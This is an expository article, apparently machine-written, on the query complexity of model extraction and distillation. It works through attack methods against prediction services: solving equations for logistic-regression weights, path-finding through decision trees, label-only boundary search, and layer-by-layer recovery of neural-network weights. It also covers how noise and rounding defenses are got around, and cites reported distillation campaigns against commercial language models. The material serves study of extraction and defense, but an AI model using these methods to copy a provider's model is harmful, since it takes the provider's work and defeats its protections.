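# Query complexity of model extraction and whether it bounds the distillation of language model capabilities

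## What is copied, and what counts as a query

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model when you can only send it inputs and read its outputs. Security researchers study it as a form of theft. Learning theorists have long worked on nearly the same problem, recovering an unknown function from examples of its values. Both groups ask how many inputs the copier needs, and that number is the query complexity of the extraction.

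The question matters in practice to companies that sell access to large language models. These companies can count the inputs a rival sends. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported tracing over 16 million exchanges to three other laboratories. It later attributed more than 151 million to the Chinese company Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). A provider would like a theorem for deciding whether that many exchanges are enough to copy the model. Whether any of the many theorems on query complexity applies here depends on what "copy" means and on what the rival gets back for each input.

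The teacher is the model that someone queries and copies; the security literature also calls it the target or victim. The student is the model that learns from the teacher's outputs. A query is one input sent to the teacher together with the output it returns, so a customer who sends the same prompt five times has made five queries. Query complexity is the number of queries needed, or sufficient, to reach a stated copying goal.

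Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, formalized this as an experiment. The copier knows a class of functions, and a server holds one secret member of that class. The copier may make up to q queries, each time sending an input and receiving the function's value there, before handing over a candidate copy. The copier succeeds if the candidate's error relative to the secret function, under a measure fixed in advance, is at most ε. A method has complexity q and confidence γ only if it succeeds with probability at least γ against every member of the class.

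The copier in this experiment picks each input freely, including inputs that no ordinary user would send. Learning theorists call a query on a chosen input a membership query. In the older, passive setting, the learner receives labeled inputs drawn at random from some distribution.

### What an answer contains

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. Its least informative answer to a query is a label, the name of the most likely class. A more informative answer adds the probability of each class. An even more informative answer gives the logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum. If the service does not round the probabilities, the logits can be recovered from them up to a constant added to every score. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), an early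 demonstration of extraction against commercial services, reports that some model types took up to 100 times more queries to extract with labels alone.

A language model computes a logit for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. It converts the logits to probabilities, draws one token at random, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A service that returns only sampled text therefore hides the probabilities and shows one draw from them at each position. But one query can return thousands of tokens, so the number of queries only loosely measures how much the student received.

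Some models also write a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that precedes the final answer. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* distinguishes what users normally see (final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions) from the exact traces, which the company tries to keep hidden. Text with a trace is a different type of answer from text without one, so a result about the first need not hold for the second.

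Training a student on a teacher's outputs is called distillation, and it began as a way for engineers to shrink models of their own. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, introduced the term and credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version of the idea. Their student learns from soft labels, meaning the teacher's whole set of class probabilities. A photograph of a BMW has a very small chance of passing for a garbage truck and a much smaller one of passing for a carrot, and the ratio between those two chances is information that the label "BMW" leaves out. Since tiny probabilities have almost no effect on training, Hinton and his co-authors first divided the logits z by a temperature T, which flattens the distribution:

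q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

In a test on handwritten digits, the large teacher network made 67 errors and a smaller network trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's soft labels at a temperature of 20. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. The student still learned to recognise most 3s from the soft labels on other digits. It correctly classified 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test, and 98.6% of them after the researchers adjusted a single bias term to suit the test set.

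Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied the method to machine translation, where the output is a sentence. In their word-level version, the student matches the teacher's probabilities for each next word. The sequence-level version would ideally match the probabilities of whole sentences, but there are far too many possible sentences to sum over. Kim and Rush replaced the sum with one sentence per input, found by beam search, a procedure that extends several promising partial sentences at once and keeps the best. They then trained the student on those sentences as if a human translator had written them. With the narrowest search, the teacher assigned the chosen sentence an average probability of only 1.3% on the German data, but a much smaller student still came close to the teacher's performance. Kim and Rush noted that random samples from the teacher could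 replace the beam-search output. Training a student this way requires only the text that a language-model service sells, without the teacher's probabilities.

### Four copying goals

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) ranks the goals of extraction by difficulty. The hardest goal that inputs and outputs allow is functional equivalence, where the copy gives the same output as the teacher on every input. Copying the teacher's exact weights is not realistic, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, in the common ReLU type of network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged.

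Fidelity is a weaker standard. It is the share of inputs from a stated distribution on which the copy and the teacher agree. A copy can match the teacher well on test data that resembles the training data but badly on inputs spread evenly over the whole input space, so Tramèr and colleagues measured disagreement on both.

The easiest of the three is task accuracy, the share of inputs on which the student gives the correct answer. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) distinguishes this from fidelity, which is measured against the teacher's labels instead of the true ones. When the teacher is wrong, a student that gives the same answer gains fidelity but loses accuracy.

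These three goals can be ranked, because reaching one guarantees something about the next. A functionally equivalent copy has 100% fidelity on any distribution. If the teacher is right on 90% of inputs and the student agrees with it on 95%, the student is right on at least 85%. The guarantee does not hold in reverse, since two classifiers that are each right on 90% of inputs may agree on as few as 80%.

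A model that draws its text at random often gives different outputs for the same prompt, so equivalence means that the student and teacher assign the same probability to every possible output. Fidelity is then measured as a distance between the two sets of probabilities, such as half the sum of the absolute differences, which Tramèr and colleagues used for class probabilities. If the teacher gives two continuations 70% and 30% and the student gives them 60% and 40%, that distance is 0.1.

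The fourth goal is capability transfer, in which the student becomes able to do tasks the teacher can do, whether or not it answers in the same way. This is what distillers of language models want. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes their campaigns as attempts to extract one model's capabilities and replicate them in another. Capability transfer does not in general fit one step below task accuracy, although the two nearly coincide for a narrow task with one right answer.

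A capability has no single reference output. Two correct programs can share almost no lines, so a student may fully acquire the skill while its agreement with the teacher's text stays near zero. A student can also agree with the teacher on most prompts and still lack the skill. If 1% of prompts are hard problems, it could match the teacher on the other 99% and solve none of the hard ones. The queries also don't have to come from the task in question. OpenAI warns that a student trained on many harmless coding answers may pick up skills that are also useful in a cyberattack.

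The other reason, and I think the weightier one for any attempt to count queries, is that the number depends on the student.

In the extraction experiment, the copier starts out knowing only the class of functions, whereas a distiller starts with a pretrained model that can already read, write and reason to some degree. According to *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the result depends partly on the number of outputs collected and partly on the computing power available for training. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) similarly attributes the success of published classifier extractions mostly to data the copier held before the first query. The number of queries needed to transfer a capability therefore depends on the teacher, the student and the set of tasks, and a strong student may need far fewer than a weak one.

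### Upper and lower bounds

An upper bound is a proof that some method succeeds with at most a given number of queries. The proof usually presents the method and analyzes it. A lower bound is a proof that every possible method needs at least a given number of queries. The usual proof shows that after too few queries, several quite different teachers would have given exactly the same answers, so no method could determine which teacher was queried.

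Only a lower bound on the number of queries needed to copy a model could reassure its provider. Suppose the best known method takes a billion queries, and a rival has made ten million. The billion is only an upper bound, and a better method may lower it. A proof that no method can succeed with fewer than a hundred million would show that the rival has made too few queries, as long as the proof covered the provider's situation.

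A bound must specify the copying goal, the type of answer, the class of teachers, and the error and confidence it allows. The class is the easiest to overlook. If it has only one member, the query complexity is zero, because the student can write down that member without asking anything. The difficulty of copying comes from the number of different teachers that remain possible.

A theorem by Jagielski and colleagues shows how much the query count depends on these details. It covers networks with one hidden layer of 3k neurons, inputs whose features take p possible values, and answers in the form of logits. Some of these networks need on the order of p^k queries to extract, because they return zero on all but a fraction p^−k of the inputs, and the copier has to find that fraction. With the 256 values of an ordinary image pixel and k = 10, this comes to about 10^24 queries. That count is for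 functional equivalence. A student that always returns zero needs no queries and still agrees with such a teacher on almost every input drawn uniformly at random. The theorem also applies to the worst networks in the class, and a provider's own network may be easier to extract.

Some bounds do carry over from one setting to another, in these directions:

| What changes | An upper bound still holds | A lower bound still holds |
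|---|---|---|
| Goal | for an easier goal on the same scale | for a harder goal on the same scale |
| Answer | if answers contain more | if answers contain less |
| Class of teachers | for a smaller class | for a larger class |
| Choice of inputs | if a learner limited to random inputs may now choose | if a learner free to choose must now take random inputs |

### A threshold between 0 and 1

The smallest useful example is a teacher with one secret threshold θ between 0 and 1. It labels inputs at or above θ as 1 and inputs below θ as 0. The student follows the same kind of rule with its own threshold. Its error is the distance between the two thresholds, which is also the share of evenly spread inputs on which the student and teacher disagree. The allowed error in this example is 0.001, or 99.9% fidelity.

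A student that may choose its inputs can use binary search. It first queries 0.5. A label of 1 means that θ lies in the lower half of the interval, and a label of 0 means that it lies in the upper half. The student next queries the middle of that half, and so on. After n queries the remaining interval has length 2^−n, and the student puts its threshold at the upper end. Nine queries leave a possible error of 1/512, or about 0.002, which is too large. Ten reduce it to 1/1,024, just under 0.001.

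Now let the inputs arrive at random, evenly spread over the interval, and let the student again set its threshold at the smallest input it has seen with the label 1. Its error exceeds 0.001 only if no input fell into the stretch of length 0.001 directly above θ. A single input misses that stretch with probability 0.999, and n independent inputs all miss it with probability 0.999^n. For 95% confidence this must be at most 0.05:

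n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

So extraction takes about 3,000 queries with random inputs and 10 with chosen ones, and the gap widens as the allowed error ε shrinks. At an error of 0.0001, the figures are about 30,000 and 14. According to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the number of random queries generally grows roughly as 1/ε, and the number of chosen queries as log(1/ε).

Both figures are upper bounds, and the student can lower them by putting its threshold in the middle of the remaining gap. Nine chosen queries then suffice, or about 1,500 random ones. Eight chosen queries are not enough under any rule. Eight labels can form at most 2^8 = 256 patterns, so a student with a fixed method ends up with one of at most 256 thresholds. Each threshold is close enough only for teachers within a range of length 0.002, so together they cover at most 0.512 of the interval. The method therefore fails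 for almost half of the possible teachers, and a method that makes random choices does no better on average. A provider that knew only the method with random inputs, and had counted a hundred queries, would have been wrong to conclude from the figure of 3,000 that its model was safe.

The number of queries needed also depends on the goal and on what the teacher returns. Suppose the correct boundary for the task is 0.5, the teacher's boundary is 0.51, and the student's maker already knows the correct one. If the goal is task accuracy, the maker needs no queries, and the student is more accurate than the teacher. If the goal is to copy the teacher's boundary θ, and the teacher returns the score x − θ instead of a label, one query at any x is enough to compute θ exactly. If the teacher multiplies that score by a second secret number, two queries at different inputs are enough, since they give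 two linear equations in two unknowns.

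## Query bounds for linear models and decision trees

Solving linear equations for secret numbers also works with more inputs, and it is enough to copy one of the most widely used classifiers. A logistic regression multiplies each of its d input features by a weight, adds up the results together with an offset β, and turns this score into the probability p of one of two classes:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

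Here w·x stands for w_1x_1 + ... + w_dx_d. Taking the natural logarithm of the odds recovers the score:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

If the teacher returns p, each query gives the student one linear equation in the d + 1 unknowns. After d + 1 queries, the student can solve for all the unknowns if the equations are linearly independent.

Suppose the teacher has two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and an offset of 0.5. The student queries (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and the teacher returns probabilities of 0.622, 0.924 and 0.378. The log-odds of the unrounded probabilities are 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5. The first is the offset. Subtracting it from the second gives the weight 2, and subtracting it from the third gives the weight −1.

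If the weights can be any real numbers, no method recovers them with fewer than d + 1 queries, because d equations leave at least a line of solutions. The upper and lower bounds are therefore both d + 1. Prior knowledge lowers the number of queries needed. In a model with two features, a student who knows that the offset and both weights are whole numbers from 0 to 9 needs only one query, (0.1, 0.01). Log-odds of 3.72, for example, can only mean an offset of 3 and weights of 7 and 2.

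Tramèr and colleagues ran the equation-solving attack on logistic regressions they had trained on public data sets. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the teacher on every tested input, and their probabilities differed from the teacher's by less than one part in a billion. The number of queries does not depend on the size of the teacher's training set, so someone could pay a service for a few dozen predictions and copy a model that had taken a very large data set to train.

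With c classes there are c(d + 1) unknowns, and the equations are no longer linear. The researchers solved them by numerical optimization, and c(d + 1) queries were enough for a perfect copy in every case. Fewer queries came close for one model with 530 unknowns, since each answer contains several probabilities: after 265 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of the test data.

### Finding the branches of a decision tree

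A decision tree sends an input through a series of tests on single features, such as whether a size is at most 40, until it reaches a leaf, which holds a label and often a confidence score. All inputs that reach the same leaf get the same answer, so an attacker has no smooth formula to solve. Tramèr and colleagues found that the label and score together can instead be used to identify the leaf, although several leaves may share the same pair.

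The path-finding attack starts from a random input and changes one feature at a time. In the paper's example, the input has size 50 and color red. Sizes of 0 and 100 lead to other leaves, and binary search shows that the leaf changes at 40 and 60. The student also tries every other color. These queries reveal the conditions for this leaf (red, with a size between 40 and 60) and yield several inputs that lead to unexplored leaves. The student repeats the procedure from each of those inputs until no new leaf turns up.

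The attack finds every leaf if each leaf has a different name and no two thresholds are too close together for the search to tell apart. To see why, suppose it missed one. Among all pairs of a visited leaf and a missed leaf, take the pair whose paths separate at the deepest node. When the student explored the visited leaf, it varied the feature tested at that node and so reached some leaf on the other side. That leaf's path separates from the missed leaf's path at a deeper node, which contradicts the choice of pair.

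For a tree with m leaves and d yes-or-no features, the attack needs on the order of m·d queries. With numeric features, the attack must find each threshold by binary search, and the bound rises to the order of m²·d·log(b/g), where b is the range of a feature and g is the precision of the search. An exact copy needs at least m queries in the worst case, because a leaf's label can't be determined from queries that never reach it.

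Tramèr and colleagues tried the attack on eight trees that users of the prediction service BigML had made public. It perfectly copied the three trees in which every leaf had a different name. The largest of these, with 318 leaves, took 101,057 queries. For a tree with 193 leaves but only 28 different names, the copy matched the teacher on 92% of the test data and 86% of evenly spread inputs.

BigML also accepted incomplete inputs. If an input lacked the feature tested at a node, the service returned the answer stored at that node. A student could therefore start with a blank input and uncover the tree from the top down. This reduced the count for the largest tree to 29,609 queries, or about 93 per leaf, and copied the tree with 28 names perfectly in 4,013 queries.

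Some services explain their decisions with a counterfactual, the nearest input that would have received a different label. A rejected loan applicant might learn what income would have been enough. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) showed that such explanations reveal a tree's thresholds without binary search. The student queries the center of a region, splits the region where the counterfactual shows a boundary, and repeats this for each part. A region with no counterfactual inside it has a single label. The method made exact copies with orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding. It also works on random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, so no single leaf determines the prediction. It assumes that the service always returns the nearest counterfactual and will search for one within a region the student chooses.

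### Attacks on Amazon and BigML

Tramèr and colleagues also carried out their attacks online, against models they had trained in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML. Amazon split numeric features into bins before applying the logistic regression, so the student first had to find the bin edges by searching for the points where the output changed. Every copy matched its teacher on all tested inputs.

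| Service | Type of model | Data set | Queries | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Circles (synthetic) | 278 | 28 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Digits (handwriting) | 650 | 70 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Iris (flowers) | 644 | 68 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Adult (income) | 1,485 | 149 |
| BigML | Decision tree | German Credit (loan risk) | 1,150 | 631 |
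| BigML | Decision tree | Steak Survey (preferred steak) | 4,013 | 2,088 |

The most expensive of the four logistic regressions cost 15 cents to copy at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction. These were small models with simple structures, and the attackers knew or correctly guessed the type of model in each case.

### When the teacher returns only labels

A service can stop both attacks by withholding its confidence scores. The student then learns only which side of the boundary an input lies on. For a logistic regression, the boundary is the set of points where w·x + β = 0, which is a line if x has two features and a plane if it has three.

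Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, showed how to recover such a boundary from labels. They had in mind a spammer who wants to get a message past a filter with as few changes as possible, and who has no need for a full copy. But one step of their method does estimate all the weights. It requires numeric features and one known example of each label, and it goes as follows:

1. Change the positive example into the negative one, feature by feature, until the label flips. The feature changed last must have a nonzero weight.
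2. Set the size of this weight to 1. Multiplying all weights and the offset by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged, so the student is free to choose the scale.
3. Find the boundary along this feature by binary search, then step back from it by one unit, so that the score is −1.
4. From there, move along each of the other features in turn until the label flips. If this happens after a distance t, the weight has size 1/t.

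The example teacher again has weights 2 and −1 and offset 0.5. Starting from (1, 0), which is positive, and (−1, 0), which is negative, the student finds the boundary at (−0.25, 0). It sets the first weight to 1 and steps back to (−1.25, 0). From there the label flips when the second feature falls to −2, so the second weight is −0.5. The score must be zero at (−0.25, 0), so the offset is 0.25. All three numbers are half the teacher's, and the copy gives the same label as the teacher everywhere. The student can't recover the factor of two from labels, but it only affects how steeply the probability rises near the boundary.

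Lowd and Meek proved that this procedure finds each weight to within a factor of 1 + ε in a polynomial number of queries, if no nonzero weight is too small relative to another. Chandrasekaran and colleagues put the number of queries on the order of d·log(1/(aε)), where a is the smallest weight divided by the length of the weight vector. A very small weight takes more queries to find because the student has to move a long way before the label flips.

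The line search also fails when features can only be on or off, as with the presence of a word in an email. Lowd and Meek proved that, in this case, deciding whether a given feature can ever change the label is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. This result concerns computing time and sets no minimum number of queries. In their experiment, a simulated spammer with a list of 23,000 words still found a way to disguise spam after a median of 119,000 queries against one filter and 261,000 against another, usually with at most 17% more changes than the minimum.

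Tramèr and colleagues could still copy models when the scores were withheld, but they needed more queries. On their two-class logistic regressions, the Lowd–Meek attack took about 2,050 queries on average, about 50 times as many as equation solving. They needed fewer queries when they trained a student on a few labeled inputs, queried the points it was least certain about, and trained it again. This method took 827 queries on average to exceed 99% agreement. For models with more than two classes, it took about 26,000 queries on average to exceed 99.9%, compared with 260 for equation solving.

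#### Active learning

Active learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose the most informative inputs to label. It developed because human labelers are expensive. Chandrasekaran and colleagues observed that any active learner that may invent its own inputs is also an extraction attack, since a copier can run the learner and send its queries to the service. If the learner needs q queries to reach error ε with probability 1 − δ, so does the copier. Every upper bound on the number of queries such a learner needs is therefore also an upper bound for extraction.

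The best-known result concerns half-spaces, which are classifiers with a flat boundary. A single threshold is a half-space with one input. With d inputs, both label counts grow by a factor of about d, to the order of d/ε for random inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors, and d·log(1/ε) for a learner that chooses its inputs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested an algorithm of this second kind on a half-space with 64 inputs, trained on images of digits. They measured error as the distance between the student's weight vector and the teacher's, with both scaled to length 1. The algorithm reduced this distance to 0.0001 in 900 queries, which would cost 9 cents at Amazon's prices. The Lowd–Meek attack used 1,879 queries on the same data and ended with an error of 0.665, though it was not designed to minimize this distance.

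The figure of d·log(1/ε) holds only if the labels are free of noise and the boundary passes through the origin, so that there is no offset to find. The evidence that the algorithm that took 900 queries needs about 2d·log(1/ε) is experimental. *Learning Halfspaces With Membership Queries* (2020) proves that a different algorithm uses a nearly optimal number of labels when inputs are spread uniformly. A small distance between weight vectors also doesn't guarantee high fidelity on real data, which may cluster close to the boundary.

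An unknown offset can increase the number of labels the student needs. Diakonikolas (2025), in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, studied this problem for Gaussian inputs. If the student can only choose from a pool of randomly drawn inputs, it needs almost as many labels as a student that doesn't choose, unless the pool is exponentially large in d. If it can construct its own inputs, the number falls to the order of d times a power of log(1/ε), plus a term of at most order 1/ε. Some such extra term is unavoidable when the boundary is so far from the center that one label is rare, because the student has to find an input with that label before it can search between the two. Lowd and Meek avoided this initial search by assuming that the attacker starts with an example of each label.

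#### Trees from labels alone

Without names for the leaves, copying a deep tree exactly can take a very large number of queries. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the best earlier method for trees with yes-or-no features takes a number of queries polynomial in d and 2^D, where D is the depth of the tree. But a leaf that lies behind 40 tests on different features receives only one in 2^40 possible inputs, about one in a trillion. A student that is wrong on such a leaf can still agree with the teacher on almost all inputs. For a copy with error ε, Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite a bound polynomial in the number of features, the size of the tree and 1/ε.

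Their own experiments with labels alone used a general active-learning method. On the Adult data, it made 244,188 queries, compared with 18,323 for path-finding, and the student was right on 80.2% of the test data and the teacher on 81.2%. On the steak survey, the student was right on 73.1% and the teacher on only 52.1%. The two must therefore have disagreed on at least 21% of the test data, so the student copied the teacher poorly even though it was better at the task.

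### The counting lower bound

All of these figures except the d + 1 for exact probabilities and the m for trees are upper bounds. The count of label patterns that ruled out eight queries for a single threshold gives a lower bound for any class of teachers. Suppose that the student has to tell M functions apart and that each answer can take k different values. A student with a fixed method makes the same first query every time, and each later query depends only on the answers so far. After n queries there are at most k^n possible sequences of answers, and each sequence leads to one copy. If there are fewer sequences than functions, at least two functions lead to the same copy, and the student is wrong about one of them. So k^n must be at least M, which means

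n ≥ log M / log k

Letting the student make random choices barely reduces the number of queries it needs. If the teacher is equally likely to be any of the M functions, a student with n queries is right with probability at most k^n / M, whatever method it uses. A student that needs to be right only half the time can therefore save at most one query when the answers are yes-or-no labels. If the copy may have some error, M has to count only functions so different that no single copy is within the allowed error of two of them.

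The bound is exact for an 8 by 8 board in which each square has one of two labels, if the student is given the positions of the lines. There are 2^64 such boards, so identifying one takes at least 64 labels, and querying every square once is enough. Khouna and colleagues use a chessboard pattern as the worst case for their attack, in which the number of queries grows with the product of the numbers of splits on each feature. Two features with 7 splits each make 64 regions, and six such features make more than 260,000.

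For half-spaces, the bound is close to the number of labels the best attacks need. A weight vector of length 1 is a direction in d-dimensional space, and a copy has an error of at most ε only for teachers within a small patch of directions around it. For d = 64 and ε = 0.0001, the patch covers about one part in 10^253 of all directions. The student needs enough possible sequences of labels to cover the whole space with such patches. Since 2^841 is roughly 10^253, no method can reliably succeed with fewer than about 840 labels. Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed 900. Their experiment slightly favored the attacker because it stopped as soon as the error was small enough, which a real attacker couldn't observe, but they report that other stopping rules gave similar counts.

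The same calculation for general d and ε gives a lower bound of about (d − 1)·log₂(1/ε) labels. The upper bound is of the same order, so the query complexity of a half-space is known up to a constant factor under the conditions listed above.

The bound can also be much too low. It is tight only if the student can find queries whose possible answers are about equally likely. When one label covers a thousandth of the inputs, most random queries return the other label and give the student almost no information. The counting bound does not count the extra queries needed to find the rare label. The gap is also wide for decision trees with yes-or-no features, where the minimum is m queries and path-finding uses on the order of m·d.

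### Rounded and noisy answers

Rounding the probabilities reduces k. A probability with five decimals can take about 100,000 values and carries at most 16.6 bits, one with two decimals can take 101 values and carries at most 6.7 bits, and a label alone carries one bit. Rounding from five decimals to two therefore raises the lower bound by a factor of about 2.5.

Rounding also introduces errors into the student's equations. If the example teacher returns 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, the student calculates weights of 1.95 and −0.98 and an offset of 0.49. It can correct them with queries farther from the origin, where small errors in the weights change the prediction more. At (100, 200) the student predicts a probability of 0.49, but the teacher returns 0.62. When Tramèr and colleagues tested models with several classes, rounding to four or five decimals made no difference to their attack. Rounding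 to two or three weakened it, but the attack still did far better than one that used only labels. Some decision trees were more sensitive, because rounding made different leaves return the same values. Rounding to three or four decimals made the attack much less successful on most of the classification trees.

A provider could also return wrong labels on purpose. If each label is wrong with a fixed probability ρ below one half, independently each time, the student can repeat every query and take the majority answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that this turns an attack with q queries into one with

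8 / (1 − 2ρ)² · q · ln(q / δ)

queries, at the price of an additional failure probability δ. With ρ = 0.4, q = 900 and δ = 0.05 this is about 1.8 million. An algorithm designed for noisy labels did much better. It copied the half-space with 64 inputs to the same error of 0.0001 in 36,546 queries, at a cost of $3.65.

Noise raises the lower bound too. By a standard result of information theory, a yes-or-no answer that is wrong with probability ρ carries on average at most

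1 + ρ·log₂ρ + (1 − ρ)·log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. For ρ = 0.4 this is 0.029 bits. To collect 841 bits the student then needs about 29,000 labels, so the algorithm that took 36,546 was again close to the minimum. The upper and lower bounds both grow roughly as 1/(1 − 2ρ)² as the noise approaches one half. This defense multiplied the attacker's bill by 40 and left it below four dollars, while honest customers would have received the wrong label four times out of ten.

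A more selective defense changes labels only near the decision boundary. The provider learns a distribution of half-spaces that fit the data well and draws a new one for each query. Inputs far from the boundary keep their labels, so accuracy drops very little. Active learners fail against this defense because they query close to the boundary, where the labels are nearly random. Chandrasekaran and colleagues got around it with a cruder method that queries random points in all directions, adds up the points labeled positive, subtracts those labeled negative and takes the direction of the sum. An error of about 0.1 took up to 10,000 queries, and an error of about 0.001 took around 10 million. The number of queries grows with the error ε as 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε), so the defense works mainly against attackers who want a very precise copy.

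## Recovering the weights of a neural network

A neural network combines many half-spaces. Each neuron in the first layer calculates a score z from the inputs, as a logistic regression does, and passes it through a fixed function. The offset in the score is now called the bias. In a ReLU network the function is max(0, z), so the neuron outputs z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The inputs where z is zero form a flat boundary between the side where the neuron is active and the side where it is inactive.

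The boundaries of all the neurons divide the input space into regions. Within each region the same neurons stay active, so the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The network as a whole is therefore piecewise linear. Its output is continuous, but its slope changes at the boundaries between regions. An input where one neuron's z is zero is called a critical point, and the change in slope there depends on that neuron's weights.

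### One hidden layer

Take a teacher with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

f(x) = 2·max(0, x_1 + 3x_2 − 1) − max(0, x_1 − x_2 + 4)

The student knows this form but not the numbers, and the teacher returns the exact value of f. The student first searches along the line x_2 = 0. At x_1 = −3 the output is −1 and the slope, measured by querying a second input nearby, is −1. At x_1 = 3 the output is −3 and the slope is 1. The slopes differ, so there is a critical point in between. If there is only one, the two linear pieces must meet there, which puts it at x_1 = 1 with an output of −5. The student queries (1, 0) and gets −5, which confirms the guess. Any other answer would mean that the line x_2 = 0 crosses several boundaries in this interval, and the student would split the interval and search each half.

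At (1, 0) the student measures the slope on both sides of the boundary. In the direction of x_1 it rises from −1 to 1, a change of 2. In the direction of x_2 it rises from 1 to 7, a change of 6. The second neuron is active on both sides, so it doesn't contribute to either change. Each change therefore equals the first neuron's weight for that input multiplied by the neuron's output weight. The output weight is the same in both directions, so the weight for x_2 must be three times the weight for x_1. The student sets them to 1 and 3; the scale is arbitrary because the output weight can make up for it. Since z is zero at (1, 0), the bias is −1.

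The student must also determine the sign of the weights, because a neuron with weights −1 and −3 and a bias of 1 would have the same boundary and could produce the same change in slope. Since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, the two candidates differ only by a linear function, which has no bend. To decide between them, the student adds the same amount to x_1 and x_2, which leaves the other neuron unchanged. At (2, 1) the output rises from −5 to 3, and at (0, −1) it stays at −5. The neuron is therefore active on the side of the boundary that contains (2, 1), and its weights are positive. Once the student has the whole hidden layer, it finds the output weights by solving linear equations, as for a logistic regression.

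Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, proved how many queries are enough to do this for a network with d inputs and h hidden neurons. Their teacher returned its gradient as well as its output. The gradient is the slope in all d directions, and is often used to show which parts of an image influenced a decision. The gradients on two sides of a boundary differ by one neuron's weight vector multiplied by its output weight, so on the order of h·log h queries are enough, regardless of the number of inputs. With output values alone, on the order of d·h·log h queries are enough.

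These counts are close to the minimum, because such a network has dh + h parameters, and each gradient gives d numbers and each value gives one. A network with 784 inputs (one per pixel of a small image) and 32 hidden neurons has 25,120 parameters, so copying it takes at least about 32 gradients or 25,000 values. This minimum, like the minimum of d + 1 for logistic regression, assumes that the weights can be any real numbers. The proof of the upper bound also requires linearly independent weight vectors, which rules out layers with more neurons than inputs.

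Jagielski and colleagues estimated slopes from the outputs at nearby inputs instead of using gradients. They reported a copy that agreed with its teacher on 100% of test samples. In later measurements on a network with 25,120 parameters, the same attack used about 300,000 queries, and some weights were still off by 0.3. Perfect agreement on test data therefore doesn't prove that the weights are right.

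### Deeper networks, one layer at a time

Those measurements come from *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020), which treats extraction as a form of codebreaking. A block cipher, like a neural network, alternates secret linear steps with fixed nonlinear ones, and codebreakers have long studied how to use chosen inputs to learn about the secret part. The paper's attack recovers the network's first layer, uses it to recover the second, and continues to the output.

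Within one region, a network with k hidden layers reduces to

f(x) = A_(k+1) · I_k · A_k ··· I_1 · A_1 · x + c

where A_j is the weight matrix of layer j, c is a constant, and I_j is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. When one first-layer neuron switches on, a single entry of I_1 changes from 0 to 1 and all the matrices to its left stay the same. The changes in slope therefore still have the same ratios as that neuron's weights.

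The layer a critical point belongs to is not known in advance, so the student runs the first-layer calculation at every critical point it has found. Points on the same first-layer neuron all give the same weight vector up to scale, because that neuron has one flat boundary across the whole input space. Points on deeper neurons give vectors that don't match, because a deeper neuron's boundary bends wherever it crosses a boundary from an earlier layer. If the search is equally likely to find each of the N neurons, the student needs well over N·ln N critical points to have at least two for each.

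To recover the second layer, the student needs to vary that layer's inputs, which are the outputs of the first. It can calculate these hidden values but can't set them one at a time. So it makes small random changes to the original input, calculates the resulting hidden values h, measures the change in slope y, and solves the equations h·w = y for the weights w. About half of the first-layer neurons are inactive at a typical point, and the weights attached to them don't affect the output there. The student therefore has to combine partial solutions from several critical points of the same neuron, rescaling them until their shared entries agree.

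In 2020, the main obstacle was recovering the neurons' signs. The attack could find a neuron's sign by changing its value while keeping the others fixed, but only if the layers became narrow enough toward the output. Otherwise, it tried all 2^n combinations of signs for a layer of n neurons. This took few extra queries but computation exponential in n, which limited the attack to a few tens of neurons in each layer after the first.

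Errors also grow with depth. Slopes estimated from nearby outputs gave the first layer's weights to within about 10^−6. The student uses these weights to calculate the second layer's inputs, and the error there grew to about 10^−4. By the third layer, the calculated hidden values could be so far from the true ones that the attack failed. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov reduced the error with a second round of queries. The student uses its rough copy to predict where a neuron's critical points should be, searches nearby for the real ones, and solves for the weights again. The relative error in a layer fell from about 3 × 10^−5 to 3 × 10^−11 or less.

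They compared their attack with the 2019 attack by Jagielski and colleagues. The first column lists the number of inputs, the sizes of the hidden layers, and the number of outputs, in that order.

| Network | Parameters | Attack | Queries | Largest error in a weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 2019 | 300,000 | 0.3 |
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 2020 | 600,000 | 8 × 10^−10 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 2019 | 1.2 million | 0.3 |
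| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 2020 | 3.0 million | 1 × 10^−9 |
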